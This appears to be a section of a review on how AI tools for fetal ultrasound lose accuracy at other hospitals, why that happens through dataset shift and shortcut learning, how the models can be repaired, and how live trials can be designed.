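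Now suppose that another hospital's scanners make every heart look slightly unusual, which raises every score by 1. The ranking does not change, so the AUC is still 0.99. But specificity falls to 77%, because many more healthy fetuses now score above 1.75, and sensitivity rises to more than 99%. If every score fell by 1 instead, specificity would be almost 100% and sensitivity would be 74%. A paper that reported only the AUC would show no change in either case.

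*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested networks on X-ray collections other than the one each had trained on. Measures that depend on a threshold fell much more than the AUC. Most networks kept their sensitivity and lost specificity, but one did the opposite and flagged almost nobody, with a sensitivity of 0.1%. Suleman and colleagues describe a model for neck fractures whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older patients, while its sensitivity barely changed (from 85% to 86%).

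### What several hospitals can show

One outside hospital cannot reveal how much results vary from place to place. Suppose ten hospitals each test a tool on thousands of healthy fetuses and find specificities of 95, 94, 92, 91, 90, 90, 89, 88, 86 and 85%. The average is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 92%. That interval describes the average hospital. An eleventh hospital needs the *prediction interval*, the range in which its own result will probably fall:

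average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*),

where *s* is the standard deviation between hospitals (3.2 points), *k* is the number of hospitals, and *t* is a multiplier that allows for having so few of them (2.26 for ten). The result is 82% to 98%. In the clinic of 10,000, the average implies 990 false alarms, but the eleventh hospital should be ready for anything from about 240 to 1,740. With only two hospitals, *t* would be 12.7 and the interval would be too wide to use.

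The gap between the two intervals can be large. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a review of tools that predict whether treatment before surgery has cleared a tumour, found an average sensitivity of 77% in internal tests, with a confidence interval of 72% to 81% and a prediction interval of 57% to 89%. D'Alberti's team gives an interval of 83% to 93% for the sensitivity of fetal heart AI. This is also a confidence interval for an average, so a hospital choosing one of those models should expect a wider range.

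### The Dutch test of Arnaout's model

Athalye and colleagues ran the model on 108 anomaly scans from community clinics in the northwestern Netherlands. The fetus had CHD severe enough to need surgery within a year of birth in 66 of the scans and a normal heart in the other 42. Three experts in fetal heart ultrasound, with 15 to more than 25 years of experience, judged the same stored scans without knowing how many were abnormal.

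| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original live scans | 53% | 100%, by design |
| Three experts, stored images (average and range) | 55% (47–67%) | 71% (57–83%) |
| Model, stored images | 91% | 78% |

The live scans have a specificity of 100% because the researchers picked normal cases that clinicians had called normal. The model could not grade two of the 108 scans. Its sensitivity and specificity match 59 of 65 affected fetuses and 32 of 41 healthy ones, so the researchers appear to have left out one affected fetus and one healthy one. Counting both as errors would lower the model's sensitivity to 89% and its specificity to 76%.

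The researchers kept the same networks but changed the rule for discarding poor images. In 2021, the model kept an image if its confidence in the view was above the lowest quarter for that view. For the Dutch test, it discarded an image if its probabilities were spread too evenly over the possible answers. For the final decision between normal and abnormal, it had to be at least 70% sure to keep an image. The filter matters because Arnaout's group had found a specificity of only 39% on views that experts rated as inadequate. Athalye's team does not explain how it chose the new cut-off, so readers can't rule out that the Dutch results influenced it.

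The Dutch scans also lacked some of the views the model had been trained on. The national protocol at the time did not require the view of the great vessels beside the windpipe. An expert still found it in 42% of the affected scans and 14% of the normal ones, probably because sonographers took extra pictures when something looked wrong. This gave the model more views to analyze in affected hearts. In normal hearts, the model also missed views that were present. It found the left outflow view in 57% of the normal scans, while the expert found it in 79%.

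Nineteen of the affected fetuses had defects of seven types that were absent from the training scans, including 11 with a ventricular septal defect. The model flagged 16 of the 19 (84%), compared with 43 of the 47 others (91%). The difference was not statistically significant, though 19 cases are too few to rule out a fairly large one. The researchers suggest that the model flags any heart that looks unlike the normal ones it trained on.

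This would also fit the model's results on the 31 defects that clinicians had missed, of which it flagged 27. Reviewers blamed 14 of the misses on technically poor images. The model flagged all 14, whereas the three experts caught six on average. The model may have picked up something in those images that the experts could not see. Or it may have flagged them because the images were poor, in which case it would also flag healthy fetuses with poor images. Checking this would take many more normal scans than the study had.

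The small normal group also makes the specificity uncertain. With 32 of 41 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 88%. Even the upper end is well below the 96% in the 2021 test, so chance alone does not explain the drop.

The model's 91% sensitivity is hard to compare with the sonographers' 53%, because the model worked from stored images and the sonographers had the live scan. The experts had an average of 41 saved items per scan, and the model had only the greyscale ones, about 35. The experts found about as many defects as the sonographers had, but they called 29% of the normal hearts abnormal. A fairer comparison would use the model's sensitivity at the false-alarm rate of ordinary screening, about 0.2%, but the researchers do not report it. Under the bell-curve assumption above, a tool with 91% sensitivity and 78% specificity would find only about a fifth of the defects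 at that rate. This estimate is very rough, because real scores rarely follow the curve so far into the tail.

### What a specificity of 78% means in a clinic

Reviews such as *Enhancing Fetal Cardiac Care* still quote the 2021 figures of 95% and 96%. The table shows what each pair of figures would mean in the clinic of 10,000, where 100 fetuses have CHD.

| | 2021 test (95% and 96%) | Dutch test (91% and 78%) |
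|---|---|---|
| Affected fetuses flagged | 95 | 91 |
| Affected fetuses missed | 5 | 9 |
| False alarms | 396 | 2,178 |
| Positive predictive value | 19% | 4% |

The four extra misses matter to the families affected, but whether a clinic could use the tool would depend more on the false alarms. The tool would flag more than one woman in five, and 24 of every 25 flags would be wrong. Given the confidence interval for specificity, the number of false alarms could be from about 1,200 to 3,600.

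The model might perform better in live use. The experts' specificity was no higher on the same images, which suggests that the images were partly responsible for the model's false positives, and a sonographer who saw a flag could take another image immediately. Athalye and colleagues accept that the model cannot replace a trained clinician in deciding whom to refer. They call for a larger study on consecutive scans from community clinics.

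### Newer external tests

Three studies from 2026 tested models on ultrasound scans from other hospitals. *uFlowAM* looks for abnormal blood flow in the heart in early pregnancy, and the model by Azzam and colleagues looks for CHD in a whole examination. The third model, by Sun, Shi and colleagues (*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, 2026), uses images from 20 to 23 weeks to predict whether a baby will be born small, meaning below the 10th percentile of weight for its sex and gestational age. They built it at a hospital in Jinan, China, and tested it at another in Binzhou. Each cell in the table gives the internal result and then the external one.

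| Study | New scans | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *uFlowAM* | Several centres | 0.94, 0.92 | 92%, 90% | 88%, 86% |
| Sun and colleagues | One hospital | 0.87, 0.80 | 81%, 84% | 77%, 65% |
| Azzam and colleagues | Colombian dataset CARDIUM | 0.985, 0.513 | 97%, not given | 99%, not given |

The *uFlowAM* result is encouraging because the threshold stayed fixed and accuracy hardly changed. But 60% of the fetuses had CHD and all came from referred pregnancies, so the test provides little evidence about how the model would perform in screening.

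Sun and colleagues also kept the weights and the threshold fixed. The sensitivity and specificity in the table are calculated from their published accuracy, precision and F1 score. As with the chest X-rays, sensitivity held up but specificity fell, here by about 12 points. Among 10,000 pregnancies, of which about 1,000 would by definition end in a small baby, false alarms would rise from about 2,070 to 3,150.

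The way the researchers handled poor images weakens this test. The Binzhou hospital supplied 2,035 images, five from each of 407 pregnancies. After a quality check meant to remove images with almost no signal, 407 were left. The published results fit exactly one image from each pregnancy, 164 with a small baby and 243 without. A check that judged images one at a time would be unlikely to leave exactly one from every pregnancy, so the paper probably omits a step. Readers cannot tell how the researchers chose which images to keep.

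The CARDIUM test has the largest drop, to an AUC of 0.513, which is no better than guessing. Azzam and colleagues also tested their own reproduction of Arnaout's model, which had an AUC of 0.506, and FetalCLIP, a general model for fetal ultrasound, which had 0.571. The test included only 23 fetuses with CHD among 790, so each AUC is uncertain by about 0.12 either way and the three models can't be ranked. The reproduction may also differ from Arnaout's original model, so its result does not contradict the Dutch one.

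The team's abstract emphasises a much better AUC, 0.944, from a version of the model that the team had adjusted to the Colombian scans using the images but not the diagnoses. This is a reasonable way to prepare a model for a new hospital, but the team measured accuracy on the same scans, so the result is not a test of a finished model. Adjusting the model on some of a hospital's scans and testing it on the rest would show how well the method works.

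Azzam's team removed all colour Doppler images from CARDIUM, which excluded about 70% of the affected fetuses and about a quarter of the healthy ones, presumably because doctors switch on colour when they suspect a defect. This left 767 healthy fetuses and 23 of the 79 or so affected ones, so the AUC covers only the minority of affected fetuses that had greyscale images.

### A vision-language model and its general rivals

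Vision-language models take in images and text and write text, so one model can draft a report and name a diagnosis. In *Epistemic-aware Vision-Language Foundation Model for Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) built one called FetalMind with scans from 12 medical centres, using nine for training and internal testing and holding back three. FetalMind correctly distinguished normal from abnormal examinations in 81.3% of cases, compared with 71.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 71.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

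These figures cover all 12 centres together, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for the three the team held back. FetalMind was trained on scans from most of these centres, unlike the general models. A fairer comparison is with InternVL3, a small open model that the team trained on the same data. It reached 78.2%, so most of FetalMind's lead over the general models probably comes from training on these hospitals' scans rather than from its design.

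The team also tested 153 cases of nine major malformations from three centres. FetalMind identified 98% of them, while the two general models called many of them normal. All 153 fetuses were affected, so the test could not measure false alarms. *Towards Reliable Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares its own system with two newer general models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.51 across the paper's measures, a modest gain over GPT-5.1's 0.48.

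### How much accuracy models usually lose

Older reviews of medical imaging are now mainly of historical interest because they cover models that developers have since replaced. *Radiology artificial intelligence* examined papers from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, performance was 6% lower on outside data on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms. According to Suleman and colleagues, 81% of these did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

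Suleman's team reviewed six CT and MRI studies published from 2022 to 2025. The median loss in AUC was about 0.03, but specificity fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Six studies of different tasks are too few to show that newer models lose less performance at other hospitals. For fetal ultrasound, the review of view-recognition tools found a median loss of 6.4 percentage points in accuracy, with losses between 3.1 and 11.8 points in the middle half of the studies.

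A slightly higher score on internal test data is a poor reason to prefer one model over another. *Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks* (2025) describes a competition in which models had to identify the molecular type of breast tumours. The model with the best internal AUC, 0.612, fell to 0.474 at an unseen hospital, the largest drop of any model. This single example is weak evidence because the task was nearly impossible for all the models. Performance losses at other hospitals are also probably larger than published results suggest, since teams have little incentive to write up a model that fails elsewhere.

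## Why accuracy falls on other scanners and populations, and what repairs it

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because of the scanner, the women being scanned, the way staff record diagnoses, or even the way a program resizes the images. The hospital needs to find out which cause applies, because a repair that suits one can make things worse if the real cause is another.

### Four kinds of shift

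A model learns from the *joint distribution* of images and diagnoses, meaning how often each combination of picture and diagnosis occurs in its training data. *Dataset shift* is any difference between that distribution and the one the model meets in use. The joint distribution has two parts:

P(image, diagnosis) = P(diagnosis) × P(image | diagnosis).

P(diagnosis) is the prevalence, and P(image | diagnosis) describes what images of affected and healthy fetuses look like. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro and colleagues classified dataset shifts by cause, and four of their types cover most of the shifts in prenatal scanning.

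*Acquisition shift* occurs when a change in the scanner, its settings or the scanning protocol would produce a different image of the same fetus. *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues, 2023) includes scans from a hospital in Malawi, taken with a 3.5 MHz probe on a Mindray machine, and from a centre in Egypt, taken with a 7 MHz probe on a General Electric (GE) machine.

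*Population shift* means that the women or fetuses differ. Azzam and colleagues used Nebraska scans from 18 to 28 weeks of pregnancy, so many of the hearts were larger than any seen in an English screening clinic.

*Prevalence shift* changes only P(diagnosis). In the same study, 41% of fetuses in the training data had CHD, compared with 2.9% in the Colombian test.

*Labelling shift* occurs when experts label the same image differently. In *BiometryNet*, Avisdris, Joskowicz and colleagues (2022) trained networks to measure the width of the fetal head on two datasets. One marks the skull at the middle of the bone, and the other, HC18, marks it at the outer edge. If the bone is 2 mm thick, the two conventions differ by 2 mm in width and about 6 mm in circumference. A network that learned one convention perfectly would appear inaccurate when tested against the other.

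Castro and colleagues also describe *manifestation shift*, in which the disease itself looks different, and say that researchers cannot correct it without strong assumptions. Several shifts usually happen together, and they can develop over time at a single hospital.

### How the scan changes the picture

An ultrasound probe builds its picture from the echoes of sound pulses. Higher frequencies show finer detail because their wavelength is shorter (0.22 mm at 7 MHz, against 0.44 mm at 3.5 MHz), but tissue absorbs them faster, at roughly half a decibel per centimetre for each megahertz. If one woman's abdominal wall is 3 cm thicker than another's, the sound crosses an extra 6 cm on the way in and out, and her echo is about a tenth as strong in power as the other woman's at 3.5 MHz and less than a hundredth as strong at 7 MHz. Sonographers therefore use lower frequencies for women with a high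 body mass index, which makes the pictures coarser.

The scanner then amplifies the echoes by an amount the sonographer sets, called the gain. It compresses an enormous range of echo strengths into a few hundred shades of grey, sharpens edges, and smooths out some of the *speckle*, a grainy texture caused by overlapping echoes from structures too small to see. For these reasons, the same anatomy can look markedly different on different systems (Abbes, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026, *Focus on What Matters*). A thin wall between two heart chambers may be a crisp line on one machine and a faint grey band on another, and a network trained only on crisp lines might mistake the band for a hole.

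Saving or resizing the image can change it again. Heavy file compression blurs fine texture, and a program may stretch the image to fit the network's input. Measurement software also needs the size of each pixel in millimetres, which ranges from 0.052 to 0.326 mm in HC18. A 1% error in this scale causes a 1% error in every measurement.

Local protocols determine which views are recorded. The Dutch clinics that supplied test scans for Arnaout's model were not required to record one of the views it was trained on. Azzam's two data sources differed even more, with 298 images in a typical training examination and four in a typical Colombian one. Gestational age also affects the images, because later in pregnancy the heart is larger and the harder bones cast darker shadows.

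Some of these differences matter more than others. Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, trained networks to outline the heart's left ventricle and tested them across six collections of adult and child scans. Cropping every image to the fan-shaped scan area and resizing it without distortion greatly improved several of the worst transfers between collections. Evening out brightness and contrast hardly changed how easily a program could tell the collections apart. Fetal hearts are smaller and harder to see, so the same differences may not matter most in fetal scans, but framing is easy to fix and worth checking early.

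### When a model learns the wrong sign

*Shortcut learning* happens when a model relies on something that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not part of the disease. The standard example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) describes training data in which 80% of X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a tube. If 5% of the other X-rays show one (an invented figure), a model that only looks for tubes has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It would miss every patient who had not yet been treated, the group that needs the diagnosis.

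In fetal ultrasound, a network can rely on the sonographer's markings instead of the anatomy. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, found that text and callipers on scans in national screening databases were correlated with particular standard views, so a network can identify the view from the marks. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested whether marks also affect networks that outline organs. They trained a network on third-trimester images, then tested it on images with the marks and on the same images with the marks digitally painted out.

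They also used 110 recordings in which a sonographer froze the picture and then added callipers and text. The anatomy does not change while the picture is frozen, so the network's outline should not change either. The table gives Dice scores, where 1 is perfect overlap.

| View | Match with expert, marks present | Match with expert, marks removed | Outline before and after marking, original network | Outline before and after marking, network retrained without marks |
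|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.770 | 0.709 | 0.891 | 0.984 |
| Abdomen | 0.821 | 0.789 | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| Femur | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.954 |
| Cervix | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.824 | 0.970 |

The recordings are the better evidence, because painting out the marks could have damaged the pictures. Retraining on clean pictures removed most of the instability. The original network would have performed worst during live scanning, before the sonographer has placed any callipers.

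Azzam's team removed all such marks, but its data contained another possible clue. The Nebraska fetuses used to pretrain the network supplied about 870 images each, and the women in the public Spanish collection about five. Nearly all the affected fetuses were from Nebraska, so a large number of images was itself a sign of disease. An early version of the model, which used every image in an examination, had an AUC of 0.958 in internal testing and 0.18 in Colombia. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the model usually ranked affected fetuses as healthier than unaffected ones, so some feature linked to disease in the internal data was linked to health in Colombia. That feature may have been the number of images. Restricting the model to heart images removed the misleading signal but raised the Colombian AUC only to 0.513, which is close to chance.

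### Moving a model to a handheld probe

In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, published in October 2026, Gao, Hart and Sullivan tested whether a model built on hospital scans would work on a $1,350 wireless probe. They trained a small network on HC18 five times to check that the result did not depend on one lucky run. A sonographer at a clinic in the US state of Georgia then scanned women in the third trimester with the wireless probe on the same day as their hospital scan.

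The network's average error was 2.3 mm on HC18 and 16.1 mm on the handheld pictures, where it was measured against the hospital record. An error of 16 mm at that stage of pregnancy is about 16 days of gestational age by Hadlock's formula.

Part of the increase comes from head size rather than the probe. HC18 covers 13 to 40 weeks, so its heads are smaller on average, and errors in millimetres tend to grow with the head. The hospital record used as the reference also adds error. The researchers' manual tracings of the skull on the handheld pictures differed from the hospital record by 10.4 mm on average, and the network's error against those tracings was 10.5 mm. For ten women, the sonographer had also measured the head on the handheld picture with callipers. Her measurements differed from the hospital record by 14.4 mm, compared with 12.7 mm for the network's. Much of the network's apparent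 error therefore came from differences between two scans of the same fetus.

The way the program resized the images affected accuracy more than anything else the researchers tried. Handheld images are taller than they are wide, but the network takes images that are wider than they are tall. Stretching them to fit squashed the head more than twofold in one direction and raised the error to 49.5 mm. Keeping the proportions, finding the head, and then running the network again on a close-up gave an error of 16.1 mm. Anyone who reported only the stretched result would have blamed the probe for an error caused by the resizing.

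The main analysis included only 18 women. The researchers excluded ten others because the tracing and the hospital record differed by more than 10%, which they took as a sign that the record belonged to a different image. They were probably right about most of the ten, since all differed by at least 17%, but the log noted a mix-up for only one. If some were bad handheld scans, the exclusion left the worst failures out of the analysis.

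### Other transfers between hospitals

Abbes and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild first-trimester images. They used 2,028 images from three hospitals, holding out each hospital in turn and training on the other two. Extra training focused on the nuchal translucency, a thin layer of fluid at the back of the neck that is thicker in many fetuses with Down syndrome. This cut the error along the edges of that layer by 11.1% at the hospitals that supplied training images, but by only 4.9% at one that did not. The test measured how well the network rebuilt the images, so it provides no direct evidence about screening accuracy.

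The FUSEP benchmark, which Pu and colleagues built from three hospitals, covers the same stage of pregnancy and probably includes many of the same images, since the image counts match, so the two studies should not count as independent evidence. Pu's team trained networks to find anatomical structures, such as the nasal bone and the chest. They scored the networks by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a network misses structures or marks them wrongly. The table gives the best scores on the view showing the fetus's full length.

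| Tested at | Trained at the same hospital | Trained at hospital 1 | Trained at hospital 2 | Trained at hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 93.7 | – | 87.2 | 84.7 |
| Hospital 2 | 96.3 | 89.5 | – | 87.7 |
| Hospital 3 | 85.6 | 41.3 | 42.4 | – |

Pu's team adapted the networks with unlabelled images from the test hospital before measuring transfer, so unadapted networks would probably score lower. Networks from hospital 3 did fairly well elsewhere, but networks from the other two hospitals lost more than half their score at hospital 3. The team attributes the differences mainly to the scanners, which came from Samsung, Sonoscape and GE. That may be right, but hospitals also differ in their staff and habits. All six adaptation methods scored between 38 and 41 when moving from hospital 1 to hospital 3. Such similar, low scores suggest a problem that none of the methods addresses,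 perhaps a difference in how the images were labelled or framed.

Sendra-Balcells and colleagues studied an easier task, sorting images by the part of the fetus they show. They trained a network on scans from Barcelona and tested it on 1,008 women in Denmark and 25 women in each of five African countries. In Denmark, the AUC was above 0.95 once the training set had more than 500 images. It reached 0.98 in Algeria, where clinics used a GE machine and the same kind of protocol as in Europe, but was lower and less consistent in the other African centres. Similar equipment seems to have mattered more than the distance between countries.

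*Whole examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* describes a measurement tool that stayed consistent on a different scanner and at later stages of pregnancy than those in its training data. Its repeated measurements varied about half as much as those of human sonographers. But the evidence comes from a small number of paired scans and covers only repeatability, not bias.

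### Tracing a drop

The easiest check is to run a few of the hospital's images through the software and look at what the network receives after cropping and resizing. If the fetal heads are squashed or the scale is wrong, there is no need to look for other causes until someone fixes that.

The next step is to compare the *case mix* of each test, meaning the types of defect, weeks of pregnancy, reasons for referral and maternal body mass index. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 masses were cancerous at one site and 447 of 449 at another. The second site had only two harmless masses, too few to measure specificity, so there is no point in looking for the cause of any change in it.

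*Reweighting* estimates how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a change in case mix. Suppose a model finds 95% of major heart defects and 60% of minor ones at its home hospital, where 80% of affected fetuses have a major defect, so its overall sensitivity is 88%. At a new hospital, only half the affected fetuses have a major defect, and the measured sensitivity is 70%. Reweighting counts each major defect in the home data 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 times and each minor one 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times, which lowers the home sensitivity to 77.5%. Case mix explains 10.5 of the 18 points lost, and the other 7.5 need another explanation. The method only works for kinds of case that the home data contain. If those data included only ten minor defects, the 60% would be an imprecise estimate, and giving it more weight would make the reweighted sensitivity less precise too.

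Reviewers examining the remaining errors should not know what the model decided or which hospital each scan came from. The misjudged scans should be mixed with correctly judged ones, because reviewers who see only errors nearly always find something wrong with the scans. Reviewers record whether each view is present, how clear it is, and whether they agree with the diagnosis. If poor images are as common among the correctly judged scans as among the misjudged ones, image quality does not explain the errors.

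Comparing scanners works best within one hospital, where the patients, staff and labels are much the same. Comparisons between datasets can mislead. Elyasi's team could not separate the effect of the scanner's maker from that of the dataset, because 1,600 of the 1,740 training images known to come from GE scanners were from a single collection that had no Philips images. Even within a hospital, staff may keep the best machine for difficult cases, so the fairest comparison is between rooms to which women are assigned regardless of risk.

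Scanning the same women on two machines is the clearest way to measure the scanner's effect, because the fetus is the same in both scans. Researchers should also scan some of the women twice on the same machine, to separate differences caused by the machine from those caused by taking a new picture of a moving fetus. The handheld study had only one hospital scan per woman, so it could show that the handheld and hospital scans disagreed, but not how much two hospital scans would have disagreed.

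### Repairs and their limits

| Repair | What it needs from the new hospital | What it can fix | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Scores of healthy fetuses | Scores that all moved up or down together | Scores of healthy and affected fetuses that now overlap |
| Recalibration | Healthy and affected fetuses with known outcomes | Probabilities that are too high or too low | The ranking of fetuses by risk |
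| Prevalence correction | Local prevalence | Probabilities from a model trained on enriched data | Changes in how the images look |
| Image harmonisation | Images without diagnoses | Framing, size, brightness, some loss of resolution | Detail that the scanner never recorded |
| Varied training data | Nothing | Scanners and populations that resemble the added data | Ones that do not |
| Fine-tuning | Local images with labels | Differences in appearance or labelling | Rare defects with few local examples |
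| Large pretrained model | Little or nothing | Shortage of training data | Shortcuts learned in the final stage of training |
| Refusal of unfamiliar images | Nothing | Confident answers on scans unlike the training data | The refused scans, which still need a reader |

**Changing the threshold.** In the bell-curve example from the previous section, healthy fetuses averaged 0 and affected ones 3.4, and a threshold of 1.75 gave a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96%. If a new scanner raises every score by 1, raising the threshold to 2.75 restores both figures exactly. If the scanner instead blurs the pictures, so that healthy fetuses still average 0 but affected ones average only 2, a threshold of 1.75 still gives a specificity of 96%, but sensitivity falls to 60%, and no threshold can restore both. The hospital can set the threshold for a chosen specificity using healthy scans alone,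 but it needs scans of affected fetuses to measure the resulting sensitivity.

**Recalibration** fits a curve that converts the model's scores into the risks observed locally. In the earlier example, where four of 400 fetuses with a score of 5% had CHD, the curve would turn 5% into 1%. As long as the curve always rises, the ranking of the fetuses stays the same, so the AUC does not change.

**Correcting for prevalence** needs no local diagnoses, only the local prevalence. The section on choosing cases used this correction to turn a score of 50% into 1.4%. The general formula uses odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

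new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the clinic ÷ odds of disease in the training data).

If a third of the fetuses in the training data had CHD (odds of 1 to 2) but only 1% of those scanned at the clinic do (odds of 1 to 99), a score of 50% (odds of 1) becomes odds of 1 × (1/99) ÷ (1/2) = 2/99, or a probability of about 2%.

| Score from the model | Corrected probability at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|
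| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 99% | 67% |

If the clinic wants to refer every woman whose fetus has at least a 5% chance of CHD, applying the same formula in reverse gives a threshold of 72% on the original scale. Leaving the threshold at 50% would mean referring women whose fetuses have a true risk as low as 2%.

The formula assumes that affected fetuses look the same in both places and that the original probabilities were accurate. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that the prevalence of a disease's causes varies between places, as well as the prevalence of the disease itself. For CHD, the mix of defects varies in a similar way. Affected fetuses at a specialist clinic mostly have severe defects, while those at a screening clinic include many with small holes between the ventricles, which barely change the image. A low score rules out a severe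 defect much better than a small hole, so the corrected probabilities would be too low for fetuses with unremarkable images at the screening clinic.

**Harmonising the images** means making the new hospital's pictures resemble the training data before the model processes them. Elyasi's cropping is a simple version. Kumari and Meena describe a more ambitious one, in which Boumeridja and colleagues tested five software methods for sharpening low-resolution fetal scans from five developing countries. One method consistently improved both image quality and the recognition of standard views. But sharpening software adds detail by guessing what is usually there. It might close a small hole in a fetal heart because most hearts have none, and a test of view recognition would not reveal this.

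Training on images from varied scanners and hospitals makes a model less likely to rely on the image texture of one manufacturer's scanners or on one hospital's habits, provided that each hospital supplies images of both healthy and affected fetuses.

**Fine-tuning** continues the training on labelled scans from the new hospital. The evidence on how many scans are needed is contradictory. Sendra-Balcells and colleagues retrained only the last four layers of their network, and the gains levelled off at about four to six women from each African centre. With all the available training images, the AUC was above 0.98 at every centre. In the handheld study, fine-tuning on two pictures raised the network's error against the hand tracings from 9.5 to 11.8 mm. With 27 pictures the error was 8.7 mm, but fine-tuning did not significantly improve on the original network with any number of pictures tested.

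The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Telling a head from a femur requires less precision than placing the edge of a skull to within a millimetre. The African result may also be inflated. None of the African datasets had images in the category "other", so the researchers used Spanish ones. A network could then learn that images that look like the local scanner's are never "other", which would raise its test accuracy without helping in a clinic. Each centre had 25 women, half of them in the test set, so a few images could also change the result considerably.

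In all ten women, the network's outline lay inside the sonographer's callipers, making the circumference 8.1 mm smaller on average. Gao's team tried a simpler correction than fine-tuning. They added a constant, estimated for each woman from the others, which cut the disagreement to 3.5 mm. Across the 18 women with a valid hospital record, the same kind of correction raised the error against that record from 15.7 to 17.4 mm. A constant removes a steady bias, but the differences from the hospital record were mostly scatter.

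A model can also be adapted without labels from the new hospital. Azzam's team used a method called Deep CORAL, which retrains the model so that its internal measurements of the images vary together in the same way at both hospitals. This raised the team's AUC in Colombia to 0.944, but the AUC of its reproduction of Arnaout's model rose only to 0.557. The method is risky when disease prevalence differs between hospitals. At the original hospital, much of the variation between examinations came from the difference between affected and healthy hearts, whereas 97% of the hearts in Colombia were healthy. Forcing the two patterns to match could make the model separate healthy hearts as though some were diseased.

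Label-free adaptation does not reliably fix a shortcut either. Lin and colleagues argue that it assumes the model has learned something worth transferring, and a model that relies on calliper marks may never have learned the anatomy.

Adapting a model to new data can also make it less accurate. *Generalizable fetal brain biometry via adaptive artificial intelligence* (2026) compared several methods for measuring the fetal brain on MRI scans unlike those in the training data. One method raised the average error on one dataset from 2.0 mm to 7.3 mm. The researchers' own method, BioTTA, did not differ significantly from fine-tuning on ten labelled scans per dataset, though 40 test scans in each may be too few to detect a modest difference.

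**Large pretrained models** start from far more images than any hospital could label. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* assembled 456,963 images from 53 public datasets. It tested the model on seven outside datasets, each chosen to isolate one kind of shift, such as the device, the operator or the image quality. This design is more informative than testing at a single outside hospital, because a drop in performance points to its cause. But size alone does not prevent such drops. FetalCLIP, the general fetal model in Azzam's comparison, reached an AUC of only 0.616 in Colombia even after adaptation.

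To refuse unfamiliar images, a tool must measure how far a new image lies from its training data. Abbes and colleagues did this by comparing the network's compressed version of each image with those of the training images. At best, their measure separated an unseen hospital's images from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.996. A measure that accurate would flag nearly every woman at the new hospital. This would warn staff that the tool was untested on their scanner, but not show which answers were wrong. Elyasi's team found that accuracy does not always fall most on the collections that look most different. Malformed hearts can also look unfamiliar, even on a familiar scanner.

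### Why a repaired model needs a fresh test

A repair changes the model, so researchers need further scans from the hospital to test it. If they try five thresholds and keep the one that works best on 100 scans, part of its success is luck with those 100. Adapting a model without diagnoses has the same problem. The Colombian AUC of 0.944 has this weakness, but Willis's team avoided it in the gestational-age study by testing its adapted model on other women.

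The new test should include the home hospital if it will also use the repaired version, because fine-tuning on new scans can erase what a network learned from the old ones. Azzam's team checked this, and the home AUC stayed at 0.985. The test should also use the reference that matters to patients, because a clinic that judged the handheld tool only against its own sonographer's callipers would have wrongly concluded that adding a constant had solved the problem.

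The main constraint on repair is the small number of affected fetuses. A hospital that scans 10,000 women a year sees about 100 fetuses with CHD. If it uses 50 of them for fine-tuning and 50 for the test, a measured sensitivity of 85% has an uncertainty of ±10 points, too wide to tell whether the repair worked. Setting a new threshold requires only healthy scans, which is a good reason to try it before retraining.

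## Trials in live scanning

Tests on stored scans can measure how well a tool reads the images a sonographer took, but not whether she would have taken different ones while using it. Many missed heart defects never appeared in the images, so much of a tool's benefit or harm may come from how it changes the scanning.

A sonographer who is told that a view is missing may go back and capture it. Software that saves images automatically may keep worse ones than the sonographer would have chosen. Tests on stored scans can't measure either effect. They also can't show whether the parents knew about a defect before the birth or whether the baby was born in the right hospital.

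### Five ways to run a live study

| Design | How it works | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The tool analyses live scans, but the clinic's staff don't see the output | Whether it works on local equipment, and how often it would raise an alarm | Staff can't react to it |
| Paired scans | Each woman has one scan with the tool and one without | Detection and scan time, with few women | Either scan can change her care, so the baby's outcome can't be credited to one |
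| Before-and-after | Researchers compare scans from before and after a clinic adopts the tool | Changes in what staff record and refer | Anything else that changed at the time |
| Individual randomisation | A computer assigns each woman at random to a scan with or without the tool | Effects on detection, referral and outcomes | Needs many women, and the same sonographers often scan both groups |
| Randomisation by clinic | A computer assigns whole clinics | Effects on a service in which everyone uses the tool | Women at one clinic resemble each other, so it needs even more of them |

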